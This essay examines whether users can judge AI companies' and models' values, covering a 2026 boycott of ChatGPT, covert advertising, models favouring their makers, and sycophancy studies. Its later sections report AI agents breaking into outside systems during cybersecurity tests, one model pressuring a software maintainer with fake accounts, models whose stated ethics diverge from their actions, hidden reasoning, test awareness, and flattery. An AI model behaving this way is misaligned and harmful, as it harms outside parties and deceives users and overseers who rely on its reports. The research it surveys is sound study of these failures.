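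There are several explanations for why people don't find out whether their choices hurt others. One is that ignorance gives them an excuse to be selfish without feeling selfish. Another, which Spiekermann suggests, is that some people sincerely believe they have to make a sacrifice only when they know that someone will otherwise be hurt. Grossman and Hua add that a sizable share may not be paying attention. AI's harms to third parties are often uncertain, and people who want an excuse will find one in that uncertainty. Inattentive people, however, might respond to the same facts if someone pointed them out.

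The way people are offered information affects how many stay ignorant. In Grossman's *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences* (2014), 45 per cent of participants stayed ignorant when they had to click to learn the consequences, 25 per cent when they had to click either way, and 3 per cent when they had to click to avoid learning.

People choosing a chatbot usually have to look for information about its developer's conduct. In February 2026, a dispute over military contracts put such information in the news.

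### The campaign to quit ChatGPT

Anthropic lost its contract with the US Department of Defense on Friday 27 February, after refusing to expand the military's use of its Claude models without contractual bans on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hours later OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced its own agreement. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that, in response, a Reddit post urging people to cancel and delete ChatGPT drew 30,000 upvotes and an Instagram account called "quitGPT" gained about 10,000 followers.

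*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates by Sensor Tower, a company that tracks mobile apps. US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295 per cent between Friday and Saturday, and one-star reviews rose by 775 per cent. Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store on Saturday. By Monday, its US downloads exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time.

The 295 per cent figure is the rise in the number of people deleting the app each day, not the share of users who left. Suppose an app has 100 million users, and 100,000 of them delete it on an ordinary day. A 295 per cent rise means that 395,000 delete it the next day, or about 0.4 per cent of users. Over the first four days, according to Lee, ChatGPT's uninstalls averaged 200 per cent more than in the previous month. In the example, that would be 800,000 extra deletions, or 0.8 per cent of users.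 Lee gives only percentages, so the true share could be higher or lower. People who delete the app can still use ChatGPT in a browser.

Measures of use changed much less than measures of anger. ChatGPT's daily US users fell 13 per cent on the Saturday and another 5 per cent on the Sunday, but part of this may be an ordinary weekend lull. Compared with the previous week, they were down 2 per cent.

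Daniel McCarthy, a marketing professor at the University of Maryland, gave a similar account in April. In the Robert H. Smith School of Business's *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (2026), he said that millions of users had moved towards Claude, but OpenAI's active users were "basically flat" in the immediate aftermath. He argued that the dispute had also drawn new people to AI assistants. These comments were about recent events and did not come from the study he was discussing, whose data ended in December 2025.

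Claude could surge while ChatGPT stayed flat because ChatGPT had far more users. Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times as large as Claude's. If Claude's audience had doubled and every new user had quit ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost less than 2 per cent of its users.

The difference in size also limits a boycott. If 5 per cent of ChatGPT's mobile users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have quadrupled. Anthropic was already restricting heavy use by April because demand had outgrown its computing capacity. A rival with better values can therefore put pressure on a much larger competitor only as fast as it can serve the users who leave.

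Other things also contributed to Claude's rise. It had already climbed from 124th in the App Store on 28 January to the twenties by 22 February, before OpenAI's deal. The top places are the hardest to reach, so the dispute probably did much to lift Claude to first. But Anthropic had also released popular products, and a new feature made switching easier by letting people import what their chatbot remembered about them.

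The boycott resembled the coffee label test more than the price test in that many users could act on their values without paying anything, since both chatbots have free versions. Some did pay, and Claude's revenue from in-app subscriptions rose by 28 per cent on the Friday and 25 per cent on the Saturday. These figures do not show how many new subscribers would have stayed with ChatGPT if Claude had been noticeably worse or more expensive.

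### Reading market shares

ChatGPT's market share later fell to 46.4 per cent, by one estimate. The Maryland study reports a share of roughly 79 per cent, but estimates of market share often measure different things, so the difference between the two figures may not reflect any effect of the boycott.

The 79 per cent figure covers mobile app use worldwide between 2023 and 2025. A count of website visits would include many office workers who never install the app, and a count of revenue would favor Claude, which earned more than 40 times as much per user as Google's Gemini. In February, Axios cited data from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Twelve models there were used more than any of OpenAI's, even though ChatGPT was still by far the most popular chatbot app.

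Even a consistent measure of market share would not show why a company's share fell. The share can fall when rivals attract most of the new users, even if none of the company's own users leave. Google promotes Gemini through products that people already use. In the months around the boycott, OpenAI introduced advertisements and a cheaper subscription, and competitors released new models. To isolate the effect of the Pentagon deal, a researcher would need to follow the same users over time, or compare places where the news spread widely with otherwise similar places where it did not.

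### What OpenAI changed

A boycott that costs a company little can still influence it if managers fear the boycott will grow. OpenAI revised its agreement within three days of announcing it.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the original wording and the additions. The original wording let the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes", but not for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) explained that this left a gap, because the government can buy location records, browsing histories and financial data from commercial brokers.

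On 2 March, OpenAI published two additional sentences. One bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and the other extends this to deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

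The additions did not change the weapons terms, which bar the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI argues that there is little danger of this because its models run on its own cloud servers, while a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself.

It is hard to say how much of the revision was due to customers. Axios attributes it to a widespread backlash and reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, approached the Pentagon to rework the contract. He told employees that the hurried announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Critics of the deal were also questioning him publicly the same weekend users were deleting the app, so OpenAI faced both exit and voice, in Hirschman's terms. The critics identified the wording that needed to change, and the uninstalls may have made them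 harder to ignore.

Customers could not check how much they had won. Axios reported that the parties had not yet formally signed the new sentences when OpenAI announced them. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), former officials warned that words such as "intentionally" give the government a lot of latitude, because it has long held that it may collect Americans' data incidentally while watching foreigners. One of these critics, Brad Carson, co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, and The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright. The critics' doubts are still reasonable, since OpenAI had published only excerpts.

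Six months later, some of the paperwork came out through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes a version of the contract, dated 27 February, in which the government blacked out the entire section on system oversight. OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement reflects its public limits on surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. A user who returned to ChatGPT because of the March revision was still relying on OpenAI's own account of the contract.

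### What the boycotters could see

The people who left ChatGPT were reacting to a public decision by its maker, not to anything they had discovered about the model. The agreement concerned classified military networks, and a user could have talked to the consumer app at length without learning about the agreement.

The decision was also partly political. Axios found people justifying their move partly by a $25 million donation from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group supporting Donald Trump. Some users may have objected to surveillance, some to any work for the military, and some to Trump. An uninstall doesn't show which objection a user had, so a developer could respond by changing its contracts, its models or its political donations.

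Anthropic was more involved with the military than many of its new customers may have believed. Lee describes Claude as having refused to partner with the Department of War, but The Intercept reports that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had all signed contracts in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million, to build AI prototypes for the military. The outlet also cites a Wall Street Journal report that US forces used Anthropic's technology in bombing Iran, including to identify targets. Customers who moved to Claude to support limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were still responding to a real difference between the companies' negotiations, but they were not choosing a chatbot maker with no part in war.

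Still, the signal was better than most. OpenAI said that it shared Anthropic's two red lines and had added a third, so customers who compared the companies' statements would have seen little difference. But Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, had given up a valuable customer, which a company that cared only about revenue would have been less likely to do. Such a sacrifice is more credible than a promise because it is harder to fake. A public refusal becomes less informative, however, if companies learn that it can bring in more business than it loses.

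According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), one contract document called for special OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was a draft, that it rejected the clause, and that the final contract does not contain it. The government's lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the statement. Whichever account is right, how readily a model refuses dangerous requests is better evidence of its values than a press release, and the boycotters in February had no way of knowing that refusal rates had come up.

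### When the model misbehaves

In July 2026, by contrast, the troubling conduct was that of the AI agents themselves. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to want to learn how OpenAI would score the test.

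A natural test would be to compare ChatGPT's daily uninstalls and active users in the weeks after the break-in with the February figures. A similar jump in uninstalls would suggest that ordinary users penalize a model's conduct as well as its maker's politics. If uninstalls did not jump, the result would be harder to interpret, because the two events differed in more than the type of misconduct.

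In February, users had an obvious alternative because one of the two companies in the dispute had visibly refused what the other accepted. After the break-in, there was no such contrast. By early September, as The Intercept notes, both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests. A user alarmed by this could reasonably have concluded that switching would achieve nothing.

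The harm was also more remote from everyday use. Users have campaigned over how a model behaves, most visibly to keep OpenAI's GPT-4o, but they knew that model from their own conversations. The agents in the July test were working on a task no ordinary customer had given them. A customer would have to judge whether the ChatGPT on her phone had the same tendencies, which might never show there, before treating the break-in as a reason to stop using it.

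## Can people tell an AI system's values by using it?

A customer can learn something about an AI system's values from her own conversations with it. She soon knows its tone and which requests it refuses, and she may notice if its answers on a contested question openly favour one side. These traits appear often, and she can see them in the answer itself.

Some users test their chatbots. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. They studied how people noticed when ChatGPT was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with or flattered users more than was warranted. Some people noticed stock praise at the start of answers. One startup founder proposed bad business ideas to see whether ChatGPT would object, and it never did. Others reworded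 a question to see whether the answer changed, or put the same question to Claude or Gemini.

The researchers searched for posts on this subject, so their data can't show what share of users notice. The tests also depend on the user already knowing the right answer. The founder could catch ChatGPT because the founder knew the ideas were bad. A client who hires a financial adviser to choose a fund usually doesn't know which fund is best, so she can't test the adviser's choice this way.

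### Steering inside a helpful answer

Hidden advertising is hard to notice when it fits the task. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, some shoppers used a chatbot that was instructed to promote sponsored titles and to hide that it was doing so. Of these shoppers, 14.6 per cent reported any bias, compared with 22.3 per cent when the chatbot promoted the books openly. Concealment made the chatbot somewhat less persuasive, but 40.7 per cent of these shoppers still picked a sponsored book, nearly twice the share on the search page.

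Even 14.6 per cent probably overstates how many people detected the steering, because some people suspect bias whatever system they use. The study's figures imply that about 12 per cent of search-page users also reported bias, and the books they named as promoted were sponsored about as often as books picked at random. A company that only counted complaints would have seen little difference between the covert chatbot and a search page with paid placement. It would have learned more by reading the complaints, since 68 per cent of the books named by suspicious users of the covert chatbot were sponsored.

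Another group of shoppers got a warning in advance and saw a "Sponsored" label on every promoted book. Salvi and colleagues scored each shopper by what percentage of the books they named as promoted really were. Shoppers who noticed no bias scored zero. The warning and labels raised the average score from 17.9 to 35.1 per cent. But 55.5 per cent of these shoppers chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2 per cent without the warning and labels, and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that people may have seen the labels without connecting them to bias in the chatbot's advice.

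The researchers offered to let shoppers trade their book for a dollar, and roughly a third kept the book. After the experiment, they told everyone which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. Among shoppers who had used a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points. Most people who had wanted their book still wanted it, either because the steering had done them little harm or because the sales pitch had convinced them.

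An older study, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), gave 60 people chatbot answers with labelled advertising. Four people clicked on the label, 27 noticed it without clicking, and 29 didn't notice it. Some people objected to advertisements unrelated to their task, such as product links that kept appearing while the chatbot helped with a cover letter. A sponsored book suggested in a conversation about what to read would fit the task, so users wouldn't have this clue that it was an advertisement.

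There is better evidence that AI systems influence users' political and social opinions than that users can detect the opinions a system favours. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant affected the opinions in their posts and the views they reported in a survey afterwards.

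People can be influenced this way even if they check every suggestion. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people who wrote with an opinionated assistant accepted only ideas they agreed with. But the assistant had already filtered the ideas, and the writers could not see what it had left out.

People may believe a chatbot is biased for reasons other than its answers. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about a policy question on which they disagreed with the consensus among economists. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, which made ChatGPT less persuasive. This suggests that people discount a source they think is biased, but here the researchers had told them about the bias, so a false warning about an unbiased chatbot might work just as well.

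### A tilt too small to notice

A bias can also be too small to see in any one answer. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested whether AI models go easier on the companies that made them. Finke and Casper publicly registered their hypotheses and methods before the main experiment, which makes it harder to pick out a striking result afterwards.

They took 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies, mostly from the *New York Times* and from Hacker News, a site where programmers share links. They asked 21 models, three from each company, about the stories using 25 prompt templates. Some templates asked whether the article was accurate or fair. Others asked for advice, such as whether to cancel a subscription, leave a job at the company or regulate it more. Other AI models rated each answer from 1 to 5 on its language, content and completeness. The answer's score was the average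 of these ratings, with a higher score meaning it was more favourable to the company in the story.

A simple comparison of scores could mislead. A company's models might be kind to everyone, or its scandals might be milder than its rivals'. The statistical model therefore separates these influences:

score = overall average + model + story + judge + prompt + θχ + chance

The named terms account for differences in scores between models, stories, judges and prompts. χ is ½ when the story is about the model's own maker and −½ when it is about another company, so the partiality, θ, is the extra favour that a company's models show their maker.

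For example, suppose a company's models average 3.4 on stories about that company and 3.0 on stories about its rivals. If impartial models from other companies also score 0.3 points higher on the stories about that company, those stories are probably milder, and only the remaining 0.1 points count as partiality. Finke and Casper then rescale this gap so that 1 would mean total favour for the maker and total hostility to everyone else. Because the original scale runs from 1 to 5, 0.1 points becomes 0.025.

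| Company | Partiality | 95% confidence interval | Equivalent in points on the 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 | 0.33 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 | 0.19 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 | 0.14 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 | 0.02 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 | −0.01 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 | −0.04 |

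The results for xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI are very unlikely to be due to chance. There was no evidence of partiality for the other three companies. The models that rated the answers did not favour their own makers' products, and adjusting for whether a story was too recent to be in a model's training data barely changed the results. The estimates for DeepSeek and Alibaba are based on relatively few stories.

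Individual answers often look reasonable. One story said that xAI's Grok had looked up Elon Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Gaza. Asked how a user should respond, Grok 4.3 called this "a transient reasoning quirk" that xAI had fixed, and advised changing nothing. A fair-minded person might say the same. People can detect the bias only by comparing many such answers and finding that they lean the same way, but less so when the story is about someone else.

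Answers from Anthropic's models could mislead a user. On a keyword count, the models questioned whether a story was genuine in 22 per cent of answers about Anthropic and 9 per cent of answers about other companies, but each doubt on its own could pass for healthy caution. The user would also have good reason to think the models even-handed, because they were the only ones that refused any of the requests, including some to make a scandal sound less serious, and two of them sometimes warned users that Anthropic had made them.

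To measure the bias herself, a user would need four sets of answers. Her chatbot would have to discuss stories about its maker and about rivals, and other companies' chatbots would have to discuss the same stories. If scores for comparable answers have a standard deviation of one point, she would need about 1,500 answers in each set for an 80% chance of detecting a bias as large as OpenAI's, or about 90 in each to detect one as large as xAI's. Finke and Casper had more than 4,600 answers from Anthropic's models alone. She would also have to score all her answers by the same standard.

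The study can't show why the bias exists. A company might train its models to protect its reputation, or it might cause the bias by accident, for instance by training them on employees' writing. Finke and Casper also consider whether a model could develop the bias by itself. At all four companies whose models showed a clear bias, the newest and most capable model was the least biased. That may be real progress or coincidence, or newer models may be better at recognizing a test.

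The bias matters more because people now use AI systems to learn about AI companies. Someone who heard about OpenAI's Pentagon agreement in February might well have asked ChatGPT whether it was a good reason to cancel, and one of the study's prompts is almost the same question. The supplier's own product then influences whether the customer leaves. Human advisers may also be biased, but their biases differ, whereas a popular model gives the same slant to everyone who asks.

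A difference of 0.14 points on a five-point scale would probably change few minds, mainly those of people who were already close to undecided. But the prompts supplied the story, usually in full, so the study did not test whether models leave such stories out. A customer who has not heard of a scandal depends on the chatbot to mention it. Asking a rival company's model is an obvious precaution, but it helps only people who think to do it.

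### The arithmetic of rare misconduct

Serious misconduct may be obvious when it happens but so rare that most users never encounter it. If it occurs in a proportion p of conversations, and each conversation carries the same independent risk, the chance of meeting it at least once in n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in one conversation in 100,000. Someone who has ten conversations a day has 3,650 in a year, which gives her a 3.6 per cent chance of seeing it that year. To have a 95 per cent chance, she would need about 300,000 conversations, which would take her 82 years. After a year without incident, she could rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates of misconduct above about one in 1,200 conversations.

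But if a million people used the model this much, they would have ten million conversations a day, and about 100 of those conversations would involve misconduct. Users who pool their experiences can therefore discover in a day what one person would probably never see. The Reddit users who complained about flattery did something similar, though their task was easier because flattery is common and easy to recognize.

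Pooling works much less well if victims seldom recognize the harm. Suppose a tenth of them do, and one in a hundred of those reports it. The million users would then produce one genuine report every ten days. If one ordinary conversation in a million led to a mistaken complaint of the same kind, there would be about 100 mistaken reports for every genuine one. An investigator could tell the two apart if the transcripts contained evidence of wrongdoing. But if no victim recognizes the harm, there are no genuine reports to pool, however many victims there are.

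Delay is another problem. A client whose AI adviser steers her into an expensive fund may not discover the cost for twenty years, when the model is no longer in use. Her report would be accurate, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between the advisers then on sale.

Choosers also need to know which supplier is worse, and that takes more data than finding a single case of misbehavior. Someone would need about 2.4 million conversations with each of two models to have a four in five chance of distinguishing one that misbehaves once in 100,000 conversations from one that does so twice. News of one shocking incident may lead customers to leave the supplier that happened to get caught, or the one that was honest enough to report it.

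Developers have far larger records to search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million internal transcripts, including tests and training runs. Anthropic already knew of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, and it was looking for similar cases. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

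Four cases in 481 million is an average of about one in 120 million, but the risk depends heavily on the setting. All four happened in cybersecurity tests where the models were told they had no internet access but had it by mistake. Anthropic found the first three in a set of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests where it thought internet access was possible, a rate of about one in 47,000. It missed the fourth because the set left out some transcripts with internet access.

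In another setting, misconduct was common. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks off. The model was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but in nine of 43 runs it took unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals could have millions of conversations without creating a comparable situation. The formula above assumes the same risk in every conversation, so it would make her too confident about what the model might do elsewhere.

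### Asking the model

A user who can't observe a model in such a setting could ask it how it would behave. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) shows that the answer may be a poor guide to the model's behavior. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the exercise and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The report says no real-world harm resulted. In its written reasoning during the attack, the model treated the maintainer as a simulated character.

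In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack in a simulation. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so in long tasks a summary periodically replaces the full record of its work. The researchers took a summary from just before the malicious submission and added information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. In some runs they let Mythos 5 continue its task from there, with a simulator producing the results of its actions. In others they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

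After about four additions to the summary, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking in every run the researchers observed, even with 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. The explicit ban worked much better than facts from which the model could have inferred that it should stop.

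Mythos 5 could evidently recognize the harm when asked about it, so its answers showed what it knew but were a poor guide to how it would act. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. If so, a customer who asks a chatbot about its ethics is testing it under the conditions where it does best.

Six of the seven models compared, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. When the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between answers and actions in just three models, all Anthropic's. The tests were simulated hacking exercises without the usual safeguards, so the results don't show how often such mismatches occur in other work.

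In a broader test with 100 invented scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. Anthropic's later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 per cent, and its Opus 5.5 never did. But the later Anthropic models also recognized much more often that someone might be testing their values. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from this recognition, even though they could run the same scenarios many times and read the models' private reasoning.

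That reasoning is not a dependable guide either. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model was told to answer as a Democrat or a Republican without mentioning this identity in its reasoning. The model left the identity out of its reasoning, but the identity still influenced its decisions. Because the model was following instructions, the experiment shows that such concealment is possible, not that it is common.

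In the institute's replay, the reasoning could mislead in a different way, by making the attack look acceptable. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in 11 to 57 per cent of attacking runs. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but a human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file.

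## Do users prefer the AI that flatters them?

Users who can't inspect an assistant's values still judge those values, partly by how the assistant treats them in conversation. Suppose a woman has fallen out with her brother over a loan, and the fault is mostly hers. One assistant tells her so, and another tells her she was right to set a boundary. The second assistant has served her worse, since she may now lose her brother, but she will probably feel that it cares about her more. If she goes back to it for that reason, she rewards its supplier for giving her worse advice.

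This makes sycophancy a bigger problem for competition than a defect that users merely overlook. A hidden commission doesn't make clients like an adviser more, but flattery might, and the weight on values in the earlier selection model would then be negative. Two large studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether users prefer flattering assistants.

### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, approved of what users had done or planned to do. The models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did.

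That figure combines three sets of prompts. On requests for personal advice, the models' approval rate was 48 per cent above the human rate of 39 per cent. The second set came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers picked 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them. The third set described harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, and the models approved of 47 per cent. The overall figure matches the average of these three numbers, so it is probably a gap in percentage points. The rates for advice and harmful acts leave out answers that took no clear side. For a typical model, only 885 of 3,027 answers to the advice questions took a clear side.

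Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested how such approval affects people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either approved of their behavior or criticized it. The first also varied whether the reply sounded warm or neutral, and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that either took their side or did not. The table shows how many points higher or lower the ratings were with the flattering replies, on a seven-point scale.

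| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Own dispute, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
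| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The live chat came closest to ordinary use and had the smallest effects, though all were in the same direction. The flattering model left people 25 per cent more convinced they had been right and 10 per cent less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had been criticized apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had been flattered.

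The integrity ratings matter most for competition because they are users' own judgement of the adviser's values. Users rated models higher on integrity when the models flattered them, and the same flattery made users less willing to repair their relationships. Participants often described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair". People trusted a reply less when they knew it came from an AI, but the reply influenced them just as much.

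Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to reduce the harm, but their experiments support only the narrower claim that people prefer an adviser who approves of them to one who disapproves. The experiments had no neutral adviser, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. They had no group that received no advice, so part of the difference in willingness to apologize may come from the critical replies making people more willing. The experiments also don't show whether a company that already flatters its users would win more business by flattering them more.

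### Adding more flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with about 1,500 American adults and 30 decision tasks, such as estimating a tax bill, splitting money between a savings account and a stock fund, or choosing how much to give a stranger. Each participant did ten of the tasks. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding. One version of the chatbot imitated an ordinary consumer assistant. The other had an extra instruction to help participants feel confident about their leaning. In an average conversation, 62 per cent of the ordinary version's arguments supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77 per cent of the flattering version's.

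Participants liked the flattering version slightly less. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They could also ask for the same chatbot in a later conversation, and the researchers honoured one of these choices for a random 1 per cent of participants. About 65 per cent asked for the same one. Flattery lowered that share by 1.5 percentage points, though the statistical evidence for this difference is weaker than for the other two. A company might not notice effects this small, but they give it no commercial reason to add flattery.

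The effects on people's decisions were also less worrying than expected. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82 per cent thought that a sycophantic chatbot would push people with opposite leanings further apart. The ordinary version brought them closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who decided alone, and made their responses more accurate in tasks that had a correct answer. The sycophantic version produced almost no convergence, mentioned fewer facts and gave the right answer less often. In these tasks, users slightly preferred the version that served them better, which is what competition needs in order to reward better assistants.

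To see what companies sell, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but none was as sycophantic as the flattering chatbot. Since 2024, the share of supporting arguments had changed by an estimated −0.24 percentage points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If adding more flattery kept winning customers, competing companies would probably have kept adding it. But the comparison covers only first replies about economic decisions, so it could miss a rise in flattery about people's relationships or over long conversations.

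### A preferred level of validation

The two studies tested different levels of flattery. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, the flattering model approved of users about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other model disapproved of them. Conlon and Schwardmann started from roughly the commercial level and increased it. Together, the results suggest that people like the present amount of flattery much more than disapproval, and slightly more than a larger amount of flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann propose that existing models may already be close to the "bliss point", the level of validation users like best.

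Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested both more and less sycophancy in one experiment. They had 200 people discuss questions such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, using one of four versions of the same model. The ordinary version had no special instructions, one put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. Users gave the accuracy-first version an average of 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. Neither sycophantic version differed significantly from the ordinary one. With only about 50 people using each version, the experiment could have missed small differences, but the results are consistent with users preferring roughly the current level of sycophancy.

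The same researchers also measured how often each version kept its correct answers when a simulated user kept arguing for wrong ones. The accuracy-first version ended up right 82 per cent of the time, the ordinary version 60 per cent and the most sycophantic version 9 per cent. People had therefore rated an assistant that gave up most correct answers under pressure about as highly as the ordinary one. Their conversations were about matters of opinion, so they had no chance to discover this weakness.

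It is less clear what users disliked about the accuracy-first version. Its instructions may have made it colder as well as more critical, and a company could make it warmer without making it less accurate. But the first experiment by Cheng and colleagues offers some evidence that this would not make users like it much more, since a warmer tone there did little to change how people rated the advice.

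*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a related experiment that adjusted how strongly a model sought a relationship with its user. Again, a moderate setting produced the most enjoyment and attachment. Seeking a relationship with users is different from agreeing with them, but companies can make a model do too much of either.

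The preferred level probably also depends on the task. Someone estimating a tax bill wants the right number, so an assistant that simply endorses her first guess doesn't help her. Someone describing a quarrel may want comfort at least as much as advice, and has no correct answer to check the response against. Participants in the economic experiment were more likely to ask for AI help with tasks that had a correct answer and less likely to ask for it with moral ones. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more harm where people's identities are involved. Politics may be one such area, but they cite *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a set of three experiments on political topics, as finding that standard models had no effect on attitudes, although models explicitly told to flatter or challenge users sometimes shifted them.

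A majority of users does choose flattery when the subject is personal. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to discuss a problem of their own with three unlabelled assistants, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 per cent picked the sycophantic one. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

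The other 45 per cent would be a large market for a company that sold a blunter assistant. Individual users may also want different things at different times. Noshin and colleagues found Reddit users who were irritated by flattery, but also people coping with trauma or isolation who sought affirmation. Some users wrote instructions to make ChatGPT more critical, which lets them correct the product without switching to a competitor.

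### Can users allow for flattery?

People who know that an assistant flatters them can discount its praise. Conlon and Schwardmann use this idea to explain why a sycophantic chatbot still helped people decide. Suppose an assistant scores business plans out of ten and always adds two points before showing the score. A user who knows this sees an eight and concludes that her plan is a six. If the company quietly raises the bonus to three, the same plan gets a nine, and she wrongly concludes that it is a seven. More generally, if the assistant adds b points and she expects b̂, her error is b − b̂, so only unexpected flattery misleads her.

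The experiment fits this account fairly well. Extra flattery affected people's decisions, and those who used AI at least weekly, who presumably knew what to expect, benefited more from the ordinary chatbot than others did. But the participants who called a flattering model "objective" were evidently not discounting much. Discounting also works only if the assistant inflates its ratings by a consistent amount. If it gives every plan a nine, no discount can tell the user whether hers is any good.

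Flattery may persist even if users discount it perfectly. Suppose users expect every assistant to add two points and can't tell which ones don't. If an honest assistant gives a plan a six, its user will conclude that the plan deserves a four. So until a company can convince users that its assistant's scores are honest, it has a reason to keep inflating them, even though the inflation no longer deceives users.

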